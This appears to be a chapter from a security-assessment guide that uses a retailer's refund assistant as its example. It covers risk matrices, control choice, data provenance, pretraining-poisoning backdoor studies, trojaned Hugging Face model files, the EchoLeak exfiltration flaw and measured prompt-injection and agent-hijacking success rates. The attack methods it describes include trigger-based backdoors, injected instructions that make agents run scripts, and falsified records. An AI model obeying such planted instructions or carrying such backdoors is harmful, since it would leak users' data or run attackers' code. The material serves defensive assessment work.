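RAND's *The AI Threat Landscape* (2026) rates each attack from low to high on difficulty and consequences. Difficulty is low if the attack takes little skill or money and the tools are easy to find, and high if it takes advanced skills, deep access to the model and a way round strong defences. Consequences are low if no data leaks and the model behaves as before, moderate if some data leaks or the model misbehaves for a while, and high if personal data leaks or the operator loses control of the system. A difficulty score is easier to justify than a likelihood score, because an expert can examine difficulty directly. But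 difficulty leaves out motive, and many easy attacks never happen because nobody would gain from them.

To rank the controls, RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* uses catalogues of threats from OWASP and from the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), a research group. RAND says only that it calculated a weighted sum of the threats. The natural reading is that every threat has a weight, and a control's score is the total weight of the threats it counters:

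score of a control = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + w₃m₃ + …

Here w is the weight of a threat, and m is 1 if the control counters that threat and 0 if it doesn't. The controls with the highest scores go at the top of each table.

A sum of this kind leaves out the cost of the controls and rests on some strong assumptions. It gives a control full credit for a threat even if the control barely reduces that threat. For example, RAND credits training staff to recognise social engineering with countering prompt injection, although injected instructions target the model, not the staff. The sum also treats the threats as separate, so encrypting data and restricting access to it gets credit for each of "Model Theft", "Model Stealing Attack" and "Model Extraction", which are nearly the same threat. And because the scores are added together, a second control against a threat counts as much as the first, even if the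 first has already removed most of the risk.

The tables list the threats that each control counters but not the weights. In the design table for algorithms, regular penetration testing ranks above encryption and access control, although it counters three of the listed threats and they counter five. Either the weights differ a great deal or the tables leave out some of the threats that RAND counted. RAND warns that an organisation's risks may differ and offers the order as a starting point. The retailer could use the same tables but set its own weights, with a high one for prompt injection and a low one for model theft.

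### The argument over risk matrices

Many organisations rate each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and again for impact. They then multiply the two numbers or look up the pair in a coloured grid, known as a risk matrix. Suppose the retailer uses this scale:

| Score | Likelihood (times a year) | Impact (loss each time) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 0.01 | Under $10 |
| 2 | 0.01 to 0.1 | $10 to $1,000 |
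| 3 | 0.1 to 1 | $1,000 to $50,000 |
| 4 | 1 to 10 | $50,000 to $1 million |
| 5 | More than 10 | Over $1 million |

The team estimates a 5% chance each year that a criminal will use the assistant to copy the customer records, at a cost of $3,000,000. It rates this risk 2 for likelihood and 5 for impact. It also expects 200 wrongful refunds a year at $100 each, which it rates 5 for likelihood and 2 for impact. Both risks therefore score 2 × 5 = 10 in the matrix, but the expected yearly loss is 0.05 × $3,000,000 = $150,000 from the leak and 200 × $100 = $20,000 from the refunds.

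The scores go wrong because they are only ranks. A leak costs 30,000 times as much as a refund and happens 4,000 times less often, so it is 7.5 times as large a risk. On the scale, both ratios become 5 to 2, so multiplying the scores gives the two risks the same rating. Multiplying would be a mistake even if each step on the scale meant a tenfold increase. A risk with scores of 3 and 4 would then have the same expected loss as one with scores of 2 and 5, but the first would be rated 12 and the second 10.

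Cox (2008) analyzed these grids mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and found that a typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. One reason is range compression, Cox's term for very different risks getting the same rating. On the retailer's scale, a 2% yearly chance of losing $2 million and an 8% yearly chance of losing $50 million both score 2 × 5, although the second has 100 times the expected loss. Cox also points out that the inputs are subjective, so two people can give opposite ratings to the same risks.

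Cox's most serious result is that a risk matrix can be "worse than useless", ranking risks less accurately than chance would, when the more severe hazards are also the less frequent ones. For example, suppose that frequency and severity are on scales from 0 to 1, that anything from 0.5 upwards is "high", and that each hazard's frequency is 0.75 minus its severity. A hazard with severity 0.4 has frequency 0.35. Both are low, so the matrix rates the risk as low, and its actual size is 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14. A hazard with severity 0.7 has frequency 0.05. One is high and the other low, so the matrix rates the risk as medium, but its size is only 0.035. Every hazard in the low cell has a risk above 0.125, and every hazard in a medium cell has a risk of 0.125 or less, so anyone following this matrix would rank the smaller risks above the larger ones.

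The more likely security risks often have less impact, since petty fraud is common and disasters are rare. Microsoft's table also lists extraction as high likelihood and low impact, and poisoning as low likelihood and high impact.

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, checked whether the problem appears in real data. They placed 12 infections that patients in Canada could catch from a blood transfusion in a matrix according to how common and how severe each one was. The more severe infections tended to be rarer, with a correlation of −0.81. The matrix showed range compression, with risks that differed by a factor of 1,000 in the low category. It did not reverse the ranking of any real infections. Reversals appeared only when the researchers generated extra data points from the trend, two of which landed in the medium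 category despite having smaller risks than a real virus in the low one. They concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not drive them. The lack of reversals among the real infections is only mildly reassuring, because few of them rated above low and a reversal had little chance to appear.

Some critics would drop matrices. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for fully quantitative assessment, with ranges of values and probability distributions in place of scores. However, Canada's health agency had years of records on infected blood, while nobody has a comparable record for attacks on refund assistants. The retailer's 5% is a guess, and multiplying it by $3,000,000 gives a result that looks more precise than it is.

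Even so, guessing in probabilities and dollars has an advantage over guessing in scores, because the team can calculate how wrong a guess would have to be to change the ranking. The leak ranks above the refunds as long as its yearly probability is more than $20,000 ÷ $3,000,000, or about 0.67%, which is one leak in 150 years. If the security staff agree that the probability is between 1% and 20%, the expected loss is between $30,000 and $600,000, so the leak still ranks above the refunds and they don't need to settle on 5%.

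The refund figure is the less reliable of the two, even though it is based on something that happens every week, because fraudsters can learn new methods from forums. If somebody posts a message that reliably gets money out of the assistant, 200 wrongful refunds could become 20,000, and the yearly loss would be $2 million. An average from a quiet year is of little use in predicting such a jump, so the retailer should also estimate the loss from each risk in a bad year.

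Microsoft now argues against rating risks by multiplying likelihood by impact for very large systems, since something that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day in a global service. It advises teams to prioritize risks by impact and use likelihood to choose the response. Rare but severe failures might go to a person for review, while frequent ones need automatic controls. A retailer with 2,000 conversations a day would see a one-in-a-million event only about once every 500 days. But attackers search for the rare input that works, so the average rate among honest customers doesn't reliably predict how often it will occur. Still, a company with a limited budget can't decide how to spend it by impact alone, because people can imagine a catastrophe for almost any system.

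Matrices are still useful despite their mathematical flaws. Julian Talbot (2018) defends them, though he accepts that they can mislead in inexperienced or biased hands, and says they promote discussion that is sometimes worth more than the rating itself. They also keep a workshop moving, so they seem suitable for a first pass through forty threats. The retailer should replace the scores with rough dollar ranges for the five or six highest-rated threats and for any rare risk with a very high impact.

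### Choosing controls and accepting the rest

The retailer can also use numbers to choose controls. Suppose that checking that each order belongs to the logged-in customer would cost $20,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of a leak from 5% to 2%. The expected loss would fall by 0.03 × $3,000,000 = $90,000 a year. Having staff review every refund would cut wrongful refunds from 200 to 20 a year, saving $18,000, but might cost $25,000 in wages. On these figures, the first control is worth its cost and the second is not, although a cheap daily cap on total refunds would be sensible in case a trick for getting wrongful refunds spreads.

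The matrix would not help the retailer here. After either control, the risk it addresses would still score 10, because 2% is in the same band as 5% and 20 refunds a year are in the same band as 200. This illustrates Cox's argument that a matrix's categories can't support an effective allocation of resources.

Some threats have no adequate control. If a team can't defend a feature without unacceptable harm to the people it affects, Microsoft advises rethinking the feature instead of accepting the risk by default. For the retailer, this could mean that the assistant drafts refunds and a person issues them.

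Someone has to sign for the remaining risk. With the order check in place, the leak still has a 2% chance of happening each year, so the expected annual loss is $60,000. But the retailer will lose nothing in most years and may lose $3 million in one, so the person who accepts the risk should be able to answer for a loss of that size. That is probably a director and certainly not the engineer who built the assistant. The record should state the risk in a sentence, the controls in place, the estimate and the reasons for it, the name of the person accepting the risk, and a review date. Microsoft's 2021 framework allows an organisation to use a compensating control in place of a critical one, and the record should include that decision too.

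Risks without an owner tend to be neglected because each department assumes that another is responsible. The IT department may assume that customer service has accepted the risk of a leak, because the assistant is a customer service tool, while customer service may assume that IT handles anything called "security". The assistant then goes live with a risk that nobody decided to take, even though it may be recorded as accepted.

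### When the buyer can't see the data flows

If the retailer rents the whole assistant as a hosted service, it can draw only its own side of the diagram, because the supplier runs the model, assembles the prompts and may pass conversations on to other companies.

The retailer can still draw the service as a closed box, with customers' messages and order records going in and answers and refund requests coming out. Since it can't see what happens inside, it should treat everything that comes out as untrusted. It can also use the diagram to decide what to ask the supplier, such as how long the supplier keeps the conversations, whether it trains on them, which other companies receive them, what it adds to the prompt, and whether it can give the assistant new tools without telling anyone.

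OWASP treats arranging responsibility and verifying external responsibilities as separate steps. A contract may require the supplier to protect stored conversations, but it only establishes who is to blame if the supplier fails to do so. If the supplier gives no evidence of this protection, the retailer should record the gap as a risk, assign it an owner, and rate it at the pessimistic end of its range until the supplier provides evidence.

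The safest controls for such a buyer are the ones it runs itself, outside the supplier's system. The retailer can send the service one order at a time instead of giving it access to the whole database, and use its own code to check every refund request before paying. Both controls would still work if everything the supplier said about its system were wrong.

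## What to ask about data, models and suppliers during training

By the training phase, datasets, scripts and model files exist, so an assessor can ask for evidence as well as plans. Most of the questions are about records of where each item came from, who changed it and who can read it. Keeping these records from the first day takes little work, but a team can rarely reconstruct them a year later.

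### Integrity: origin, hashes, versions and review

ETSI requires developers to document how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how the model uses it. It recommends recording at least the source of each item, such as the address of a scraped page, and the date and time of collection. For fine-tuning data and user feedback, it recommends only listing the sources. Microsoft is stricter in one respect, saying that teams should withdraw a live model if they discover it was trained on untracked data, until they can match it to a known dataset.

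A cryptographic hash shows whether a dataset has changed since the team approved it. A program reads the whole file and computes a short string of characters from it. Changing even one letter gives a completely different string, and with a modern hash nobody knows a practical way to build a second file that gives the same one. The team computes the hash when it approves the dataset and again just before training. If the two hashes differ, the file has changed, through an attack or an accident. The approved hashes have to be stored where the people who edit the data can't reach them, or an intruder could replace both the data and its hash. This check can't detect data that was poisoned before the team approved it.

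Version control keeps every earlier state of the data and code and records who changed what. If somebody adds 300 examples the night before a training run, the file's hash shows only that the file has changed, while the version history shows which examples were added and from which account. The history can identify the person only if each engineer has a separate account rather than a shared login.

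In code review, a second person reads each change to the training code before it takes effect. This guards against an insider, or an intruder with a stolen password, who alters the script that processes the data instead of the data itself. The altered script might relabel refused refunds as approved, and the hash of the original data would still match.

### Is the data from trusted sources?

None of these controls helps much if the data was bad to begin with, so Microsoft's framework calls for trusted sources. A developer that trains on the public web can only partly meet that requirement. The resulting risk depends on how much poisoned data an attacker needs.

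In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether an attacker could poison a model of any size with a fixed number of documents (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Larger models received proportionally more clean data. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to create a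 backdoor that made the model write gibberish after the trigger.

The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. When the team fine-tuned a Llama model to comply with harmful requests if a trigger was present, the number of poisoned examples again largely determined the result, even as the clean data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

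Producing gibberish is easy to teach and fairly harmless. Anthropic noted that the pattern might not hold for larger models or for behaviours such as writing insecure code. The researchers also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language.

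In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on partly poisoned web text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The poisoned documents looked like ordinary technical writing, but stated that file paths containing a certain company's name call for a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. The backdoor survived the clean training, and the largest model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of prompts containing such a path, compared with 13.1% for the smallest.

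That result, however, required poisoning 0.1% of the training data, or roughly 500,000 documents. In the single training run where the researchers cut this to 2,500 documents and used a rare string of characters as the trigger, the command appeared for only 1.4% of prompts. They didn't test the more effective trigger with so few documents. So there is good evidence that 250 documents can plant a simple backdoor in a raw model and that a dangerous backdoor can survive clean training, but not yet that 250 documents can plant a dangerous one that survives.

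An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, examined public comment sections as a route. They simulated the comments instead of posting real ones, and multiplied three probabilities:

- 3.4% of the web pages they sampled had comments.
- Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments.
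- 5.5% of those then passed the filters that developers use to remove low-quality text.

The product is about 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final data would have to go through about 190,000 pages. Only about 6,500 of those would have comments, which an automated program could handle if the sites let strangers post.

Hu and colleagues found larger models more vulnerable, while Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of the poison's effect after clean instruction training. Their 709-million-parameter model kept under 15% of the effect, compared with about 40% for the 65-million-parameter model. But Graf's team planted a slight preference between rival companies, such as Boeing and Airbus, which may fade more easily than a fixed command. Neither group trained a model close in size to a leading commercial one.

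A list of trusted websites is a weak control, because even a reliable newspaper may let anyone comment under its articles. An assessor should ask who could have written the text as well as who owns the site.

### What inspection misses and records can find

Suppose that 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned, and an assessor reads 1,000 of them at random. The chance that any one document is poisoned is 250 ÷ 100,000,000, or 0.0000025. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

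1 − (1 − 0.0000025)^1,000 ≈ 0.0025, or 0.25%.

The assessor would miss every poisoned document 399 times out of 400. They would have to check about 277,000 documents for an even chance of finding one, and about 1.2 million for a 95% chance. These figures also depend on the assessor recognising a poisoned document, which is plausible for gibberish but much less so for the technical prose that Hu and colleagues used.

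An automated filter can check every document, which forces an attacker to plant more poisoned ones. In the 2025 experiments, a filter that caught 60% of 250 poisoned documents would have left 100, too few for the attack to work. But an attacker who expected the filter could plant 625 so that 250 got through. Stricter filters also discard more good data. A filter that wrongly rejected 1% of 100 million clean documents would discard a million of them to remove at most a few hundred poisoned ones.

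Testing a suspicious batch of data separately can also mislead. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. Another copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists written for other users to the training data, the resulting model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Their explanation is that the clean lists provide a contrast, which lets the model connect the behaviour with the name. This version of the effect requires the same base model to write the data and learn from it, but the researchers found similar effects without that condition. An engineer who trained a test model only on the suspicious batch would have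 cleared it, so tests should use the model trained on the final mixture.

A record of where training data came from helps a developer respond once someone finds poisoned data, but it doesn't help anyone recognise the poison before training. Suppose a researcher reports that a spammer planted comments containing a trigger phrase on a group of recipe sites in the first week of March. A developer that recorded addresses and dates can list every document it took from those sites after that date, identify the models trained on them and retrain those models without them. If it also kept a complete copy of the data, as Microsoft advises, it can search all 100 million documents for the trigger phrase, which it had no way of knowing before the report.

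The record helps only after someone discovers the attack. The backdoor works until then, and retraining a large model is expensive. But without records, a developer can't tell whether a reported attack affects its models. An assessor can test the records by picking one source and one date, then asking the team for every matching item and the models trained on those items. How long the team takes is better evidence than a "yes" beside "trusted sources" on a checklist.

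### Confidentiality: records, environments and weights

The simplest way to stop a model revealing a customer's address is to leave the address out of the training data. Names, card numbers and addresses rarely help a model learn to answer questions, so a script can replace them with placeholders before training. Scripts miss some details, particularly those customers mention in passing, so a person should read a sample of the cleaned text. Sampling works better here than for finding poisoned data, because a script that fails on one type of address usually fails hundreds of times.

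ETSI requires developers to keep non-public training data only in dedicated training and development environments, separated from other systems by technical controls. Microsoft adds that research accounts should have no access to live databases, and live systems should have no access to research data. This separation limits the damage from a break-in, because an intruder who takes over an experimental tool gets the cleaned training set but not the live customer database. The script that copies live data into the training environment is the weak point, so it should copy only the fields that training needs.

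A model can still reveal sensitive data after obvious identifiers are removed, because models memorise some of their training text. ETSI recommends checking that users can't reconstruct the data from the model's outputs. One test is to add a few invented customers with made-up reference numbers to the training set, then try to make the finished model complete those numbers. If it completes one, this proves that the model can leak training data. Failure doesn't rule out leaks, because other prompts might work. Differential privacy offers stronger protection against membership inference. It adds a controlled amount of noise during training so that no single record can influence the model much, but this usually reduces the model's quality somewhat.

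The baseline documents cover model weights only briefly. ETSI says that where weights could be confidential, developers "shall put proportionate protections in place", and leaves them to decide what is proportionate. RAND's lifecycle guide gives more detail on access control, secure storage, signing and logging. An assessor can ask how many copies of the weights exist, which people and programs can read them, and whether anyone would notice a large transfer. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes, so an alarm on outgoing traffic has a fair chance of catching a thief who doesn't hide the transfer.

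A separate RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) by Sella Nevo and colleagues, goes much further. It describes 38 ways of stealing weights and sets out five security levels, each defined by the attacker that the protections should probably stop:

| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
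| 4 | Leading state hacking organisations in their ordinary operations |
| 5 | The most capable states, when the theft is a top priority |

The levels rate access controls by whom they would stop, not just by whether they exist, so a company could tick every box on a baseline checklist and still be somewhere around level 2. The higher levels involve measures that few businesses would consider, such as moving all copies of the weights onto a small number of closely monitored systems and running a programme to detect disloyal staff. These measures make sense for a company whose model cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train or could help someone build a weapon. For a business with a lightly fine-tuned open model, the weights are worth little to a thief, and the main concern is the private data they may have memorised.

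### Availability: a version worth restoring

A useful backup of an AI system contains the cleaned data, the base model, the training code and settings, and the finished weights. The weights let a team restart the service if an intruder deletes the live file. Without them, the service may be down for the days or weeks that retraining takes. The team needs the other items to remove poisoned examples and retrain the model.

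The harder part is deciding which version is good. Many companies delete backups after a month or so, which works against ransomware because the damage is obvious. Poison can go unnoticed for much longer, and by then every surviving backup may contain it. The team should therefore keep the complete set for each released version, together with its hash and test results, at least until it retires that version. The copies should be where an intruder with access to the live system can't alter or delete them, and somebody should load one occasionally to check that it still runs. (Restoring service in the middle of an incident is a matter for the operating phase.)

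Keeping every dataset puts confidentiality at risk because each archive is another copy that someone could steal. Privacy law may also require the company to delete some of the data. A reasonable compromise is to archive only the cleaned data and give very few people access. When a customer asks for deletion, the team can use the record of origin to find that customer's data.

### Models from other people

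A model file from an unfamiliar source may contain malicious code that runs on the buyer's computer, or its weights may contain a backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats these risks separately. Malware scanners are a sensible first defence against malicious code, but they can't find a backdoor in the weights.

A case from November 2026 shows how attackers hide code in shared models. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. The scan found five malicious repositories, which had 2,428 downloads in total. An account called Mir2k had added a Windows trojan, a program that gives an attacker remote control of the computer, to the end of two model files, after the weights, in a section that the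 software running the model does not read. Each file also included a chat template, a small script that the software applies to every prompt. *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) adds that Mir2k changed the template on 26 November, after people had started downloading the models. The new template made the model begin every reply with a command that would unpack and run the trojan. Three models from another account carried instructions for AI coding agents to download and run a script whenever the user typed "What is".

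The word "victims" in the title is an overstatement, because a download does not necessarily mean an infection. With the Mir2k models, a person, or an agent with command-line access, still had to run the command. Düzgün also offers a tool for scanning such files, which is a reason to read the figures with some care. Five repositories out of 3.27 million is a tiny share, but a scan detects only the tricks it was designed to detect.

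The case also shows the limits of hashing. A buyer who had approved the file on 25 November and refused any later version would have avoided the changed template, but the approved file already contained the trojan, and its hash would still have matched. A matching hash shows that the buyer has the file the publisher released, so it offers no protection if the publisher is the attacker.

Buyers shouldn't rely on the hosting site to catch every malicious upload. In one case, JFrog found a fake Llama model that contained a program for stealing passwords and keys. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), Hugging Face gave no warning about a second malicious upload from the same account, though it disabled all 13 repositories that day. Settings that block a publisher's own code help, but they can fail. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers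 Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) describes three flaws in a popular software library that let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it. It is therefore safer to open an unfamiliar model for the first time on an isolated machine with no stored passwords or internet connection.

Backdoors in weights are harder to find. Microsoft's scanner relies on models memorising the data used to poison them. It prompts a model with special markers from its chat template, collects the output and tests fragments of it as possible triggers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models that had fixed outputs, with no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Thirteen is a small sample, since a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still flag none of the 13 about a quarter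 of the time. Microsoft warns that the method needs the model files and works less well when the trigger leads to varied output, such as insecure code.

ETSI requires developers and operators to re-run evaluations on released models they plan to use. This can expose exaggerated claims or a mislabelled model, but good results are only weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. Hu and colleagues trained poisoned models that scored about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests and almost never produced the malicious command without the trigger.

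What a buyer can check depends on whether it has the files:

| Question | Downloaded model | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Do the files contain malicious code? | A scan and an isolated first run give some evidence | The buyer can't check, but the code would run on the supplier's machines |
| Is this the model the developer released? | Compare the hash with the published one | The buyer relies on the supplier's word |
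| Does it perform as advertised? | Re-run the evaluations | Re-run them regularly, since the supplier can change the model |
| Does it have a backdoor? | A scanner can find some kinds | Tests find one only if they happen to include the trigger |
| Was the training data clean? | The buyer has only the documentation | The buyer has only the documentation |

The last question can't be answered by testing, so due diligence has to cover the supplier as well as the model. A buyer should ask how the supplier would find out whether a newly reported poisoned website was in its training data, how long that would take and whether it would tell customers the result. General assurances about "rigorous data governance" are of little use. The buyer should also ask for the exact version of the model, the name of any base model and notice of changes. ETSI adds that functions the buyer doesn't need bring unnecessary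 risk. For example, a company that wants only text answers should be wary of a model that also reads images, because an attacker can hide instructions in them.

### The support tickets

The retailer's old tickets fail the "trusted sources" test, because anyone with an account could write one. But the assistant learns to imitate the replies, which staff wrote, so an outside attacker would also need staff to give the right replies. The attacker could send 250 believable complaints about broken goods, all containing the same odd phrase, and let honest staff approve the refunds. The assistant might then learn to associate the phrase with giving refunds. If the retailer had 50,000 tickets and read 1,000 at random, it would have a better than 99% chance of drawing at least one of the 250, but each would look like an ordinary complaint. The retailer could also record the account, date and staff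 member for every ticket, search for unusual phrases that recur across accounts, and use no more than five tickets from any customer, so an attacker would need at least 50 accounts to get all 250 in. It should then replace personal details with placeholders, have a second person review the script that does this, and store the hash of the approved set where the training team can't change it. It should keep the tickets out of the live website's systems and keep a protected copy of the exact set used to train each version of the assistant. If strange refunds appear later, staff can look for what those customers' messages have in common and search the copy for it.

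## What to ask about access, testing and tools before deployment

Once engineers connect the assistant to the order database and the refund function, a poisoned ticket or a careless system prompt can make it expose a customer's records or pay out money, not just write bad text. Before release, an assessor therefore needs to know what an attacker could do through those connections and how well the protections held up in tests.

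### Confidentiality: what the assistant can read and where its answers go

It helps to assume that an attacker fully controls the assistant and ask what data the attacker could read. That depends mostly on how engineers connect the assistant to the database. If the model writes its own database queries, it can answer almost any question, but an attacker who takes it over can read every customer's orders. A lookup function that accepts only an order number is safer, although an attacker can still try one number after another. The retailer's best option is a function that takes the account number from the login session, so the model never supplies it.

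Least privilege also applies to the fields in a record. To say when a parcel will arrive, the assistant needs the order's status and expected delivery date but not the customer's phone number. Engineers often write the function to return the whole record because that is less work, so the assessor should ask to see exactly what it returns for one order.

Since system prompts can leak, they shouldn't contain passwords, access keys or the thresholds of the fraud checks. The refund function can hold the payment provider's key, so the key never needs to be in the model's input. The retailer can check this quickly by printing everything the model receives during one conversation and marking whatever it wouldn't want a customer to read.

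The assessor should also list every place an answer can go. Besides the customer's browser, answers may reach logs, an analytics company or a staff inbox. If the website displays links and images that the model writes, the customer's browser may contact servers the retailer doesn't know about. The retailer can avoid this by showing answers as plain text and allowing links only to its own pages.

### EchoLeak

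A vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an organisation's emails and documents, shows why the destination matters. *EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, describes how an outsider could have taken data from Copilot by sending a single email, without the recipient clicking on anything. The security group Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and it was fixed by June (Willison, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, 2025). The flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, but there was no evidence that anyone had exploited it maliciously (The Hacker News, *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction*, 2025).

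Microsoft already had a classifier to detect injected instructions, a filter on links and a restriction on which outside sites a page could load content from, and the attack got past all of them. Microsoft could truthfully have answered yes to a checklist question such as "Do you filter for prompt injection?"

A better question is whether data can leave the system after the assistant has read something an outsider wrote. Willison's rule is that a system is in danger when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. People use Copilot to read their private documents and incoming mail, so the first two could hardly be removed, which left blocking the way out. *EchoLeak* (2025) also matches each step of the attack to controls in NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, so the relevant controls already existed, though they are much easier to identify after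 an attack.

The retailer's assistant also handles private data and untrusted content. Suppose someone sends a gift and writes an injected instruction in the delivery notes, hoping to learn the recipient's other purchases. If the assistant can read only the logged-in customer's account and its answers can't send data to outside servers, the instruction may distort the answer, but it won't reveal those purchases to the sender.

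### Integrity: what the assistant may change

Looking up an order doesn't change any data, so the assistant's database account should be read-only. Refunds need a separate function, and its design matters more than the instructions in the system prompt. With a general payments interface, the model could name any amount and any card. A narrow function accepts only an item from an order and a reason from a fixed list, looks up the price and the original card itself, and refuses to refund the same item twice. An attacker who controls the model can then obtain undeserved refunds, but can't send money to a new card.

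Validation means checking data before the system uses it. Before a message reaches the model, the retailer can limit its length, reject order numbers in the wrong format and remove text that a customer couldn't see. When the model requests a tool, code should check that the request has exactly the expected fields and reject it if it doesn't, instead of trying to repair it.

These checks catch malformed data much better than false data. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injections in documents that models used to produce compliance records. Against the older model GPT-4o, attempts to override the model's instructions worked 30% of the time, but attempts to falsify the record worked every time. Across all types of attack, the average success rate was 10.7% against Claude Sonnet 5 and more than 83% against three small open models. For the retailer, a planted note saying that the courier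 reported the vase broken could be more dangerous than one telling the assistant to ignore its rules, because the resulting refund request would have a valid format and a plausible reason.

### Why "has the system been tested?" is too weak

A company can answer yes to this question after one engineer has tested the system for an afternoon. In January 2025, NIST found that even careful testers can get very different results from the same model. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests of an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the models most resistant to hijacking. The testers used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces, travel bookings, chat channels and bank accounts. In each scenario, the agent had a legitimate task but came across data containing instructions for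 a malicious one. An attack succeeded if the agent completed the malicious task.

The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from NIST and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this particular model, using some of the workplace tasks, and measured them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, which they weren't designed for. A supplier could have honestly reported 11%, but that figure would have been a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do. The model is now obsolete, but testing with a fixed set of attacks can still understate the risk in this way.

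An average success rate can also hide the results that matter most. On five malicious tasks, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average. Getting the agent to download and run a malicious script worked more often and could do great damage. Stealing a large amount of data worked less often but would also be serious. CAISI therefore recommends looking at the results for each task.

### Repeated attempts

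An attacker can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a defence blocks 99% of attempts, the chance that it fails at least once in 200 attempts is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. An attacker has an even chance of getting through at least once in 69 attempts. One person could make 200 attempts in a few days, and a program could make them in minutes.

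Real attempts are not fully independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for strong attacks on that model of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. These predictions are too high because 4.7% is an average over situations that vary in difficulty. An attack that has failed once is more likely than average to be in a difficult situation, and so to fail again.

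So the formula is useful as a warning but not as a forecast. It can also underestimate an attacker's chance of success, because an attacker who learns from each failure may do better on the hundredth attempt than on the first. Even without such learning, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80% when CAISI repeated its attacks on the five tasks 25 times.

### How current models perform

The security company Gray Swan tested models against human attackers in a public competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models in 41 scenarios. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and hide this from the user in its final answer. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

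Unlike most criminals, the competitors could see the conversation and knew which tool call they needed to cause. But they had only one turn to mislead the agent, so a longer conversation might have worked better. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout, with no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas.

The best measurement for newer models is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September. Gray Swan tested the models on 37 scenarios with 1,804 attacks from its competitions that had worked well across different models. The table shows the probability that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts.

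| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another supplier, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%, so the choice of model makes a big difference. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2.

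However, these attacks are fixed, and nobody wrote them for Fable 5.1. Anthropic left out models that had been targets in the competitions, because attacks tailored to those models would have made the comparison unfair. A retailer's attackers will tailor their attacks, though. Given NIST's jump from 11% to 81%, it would be unwise to treat 1.0% as the success rate of a patient human attacker.

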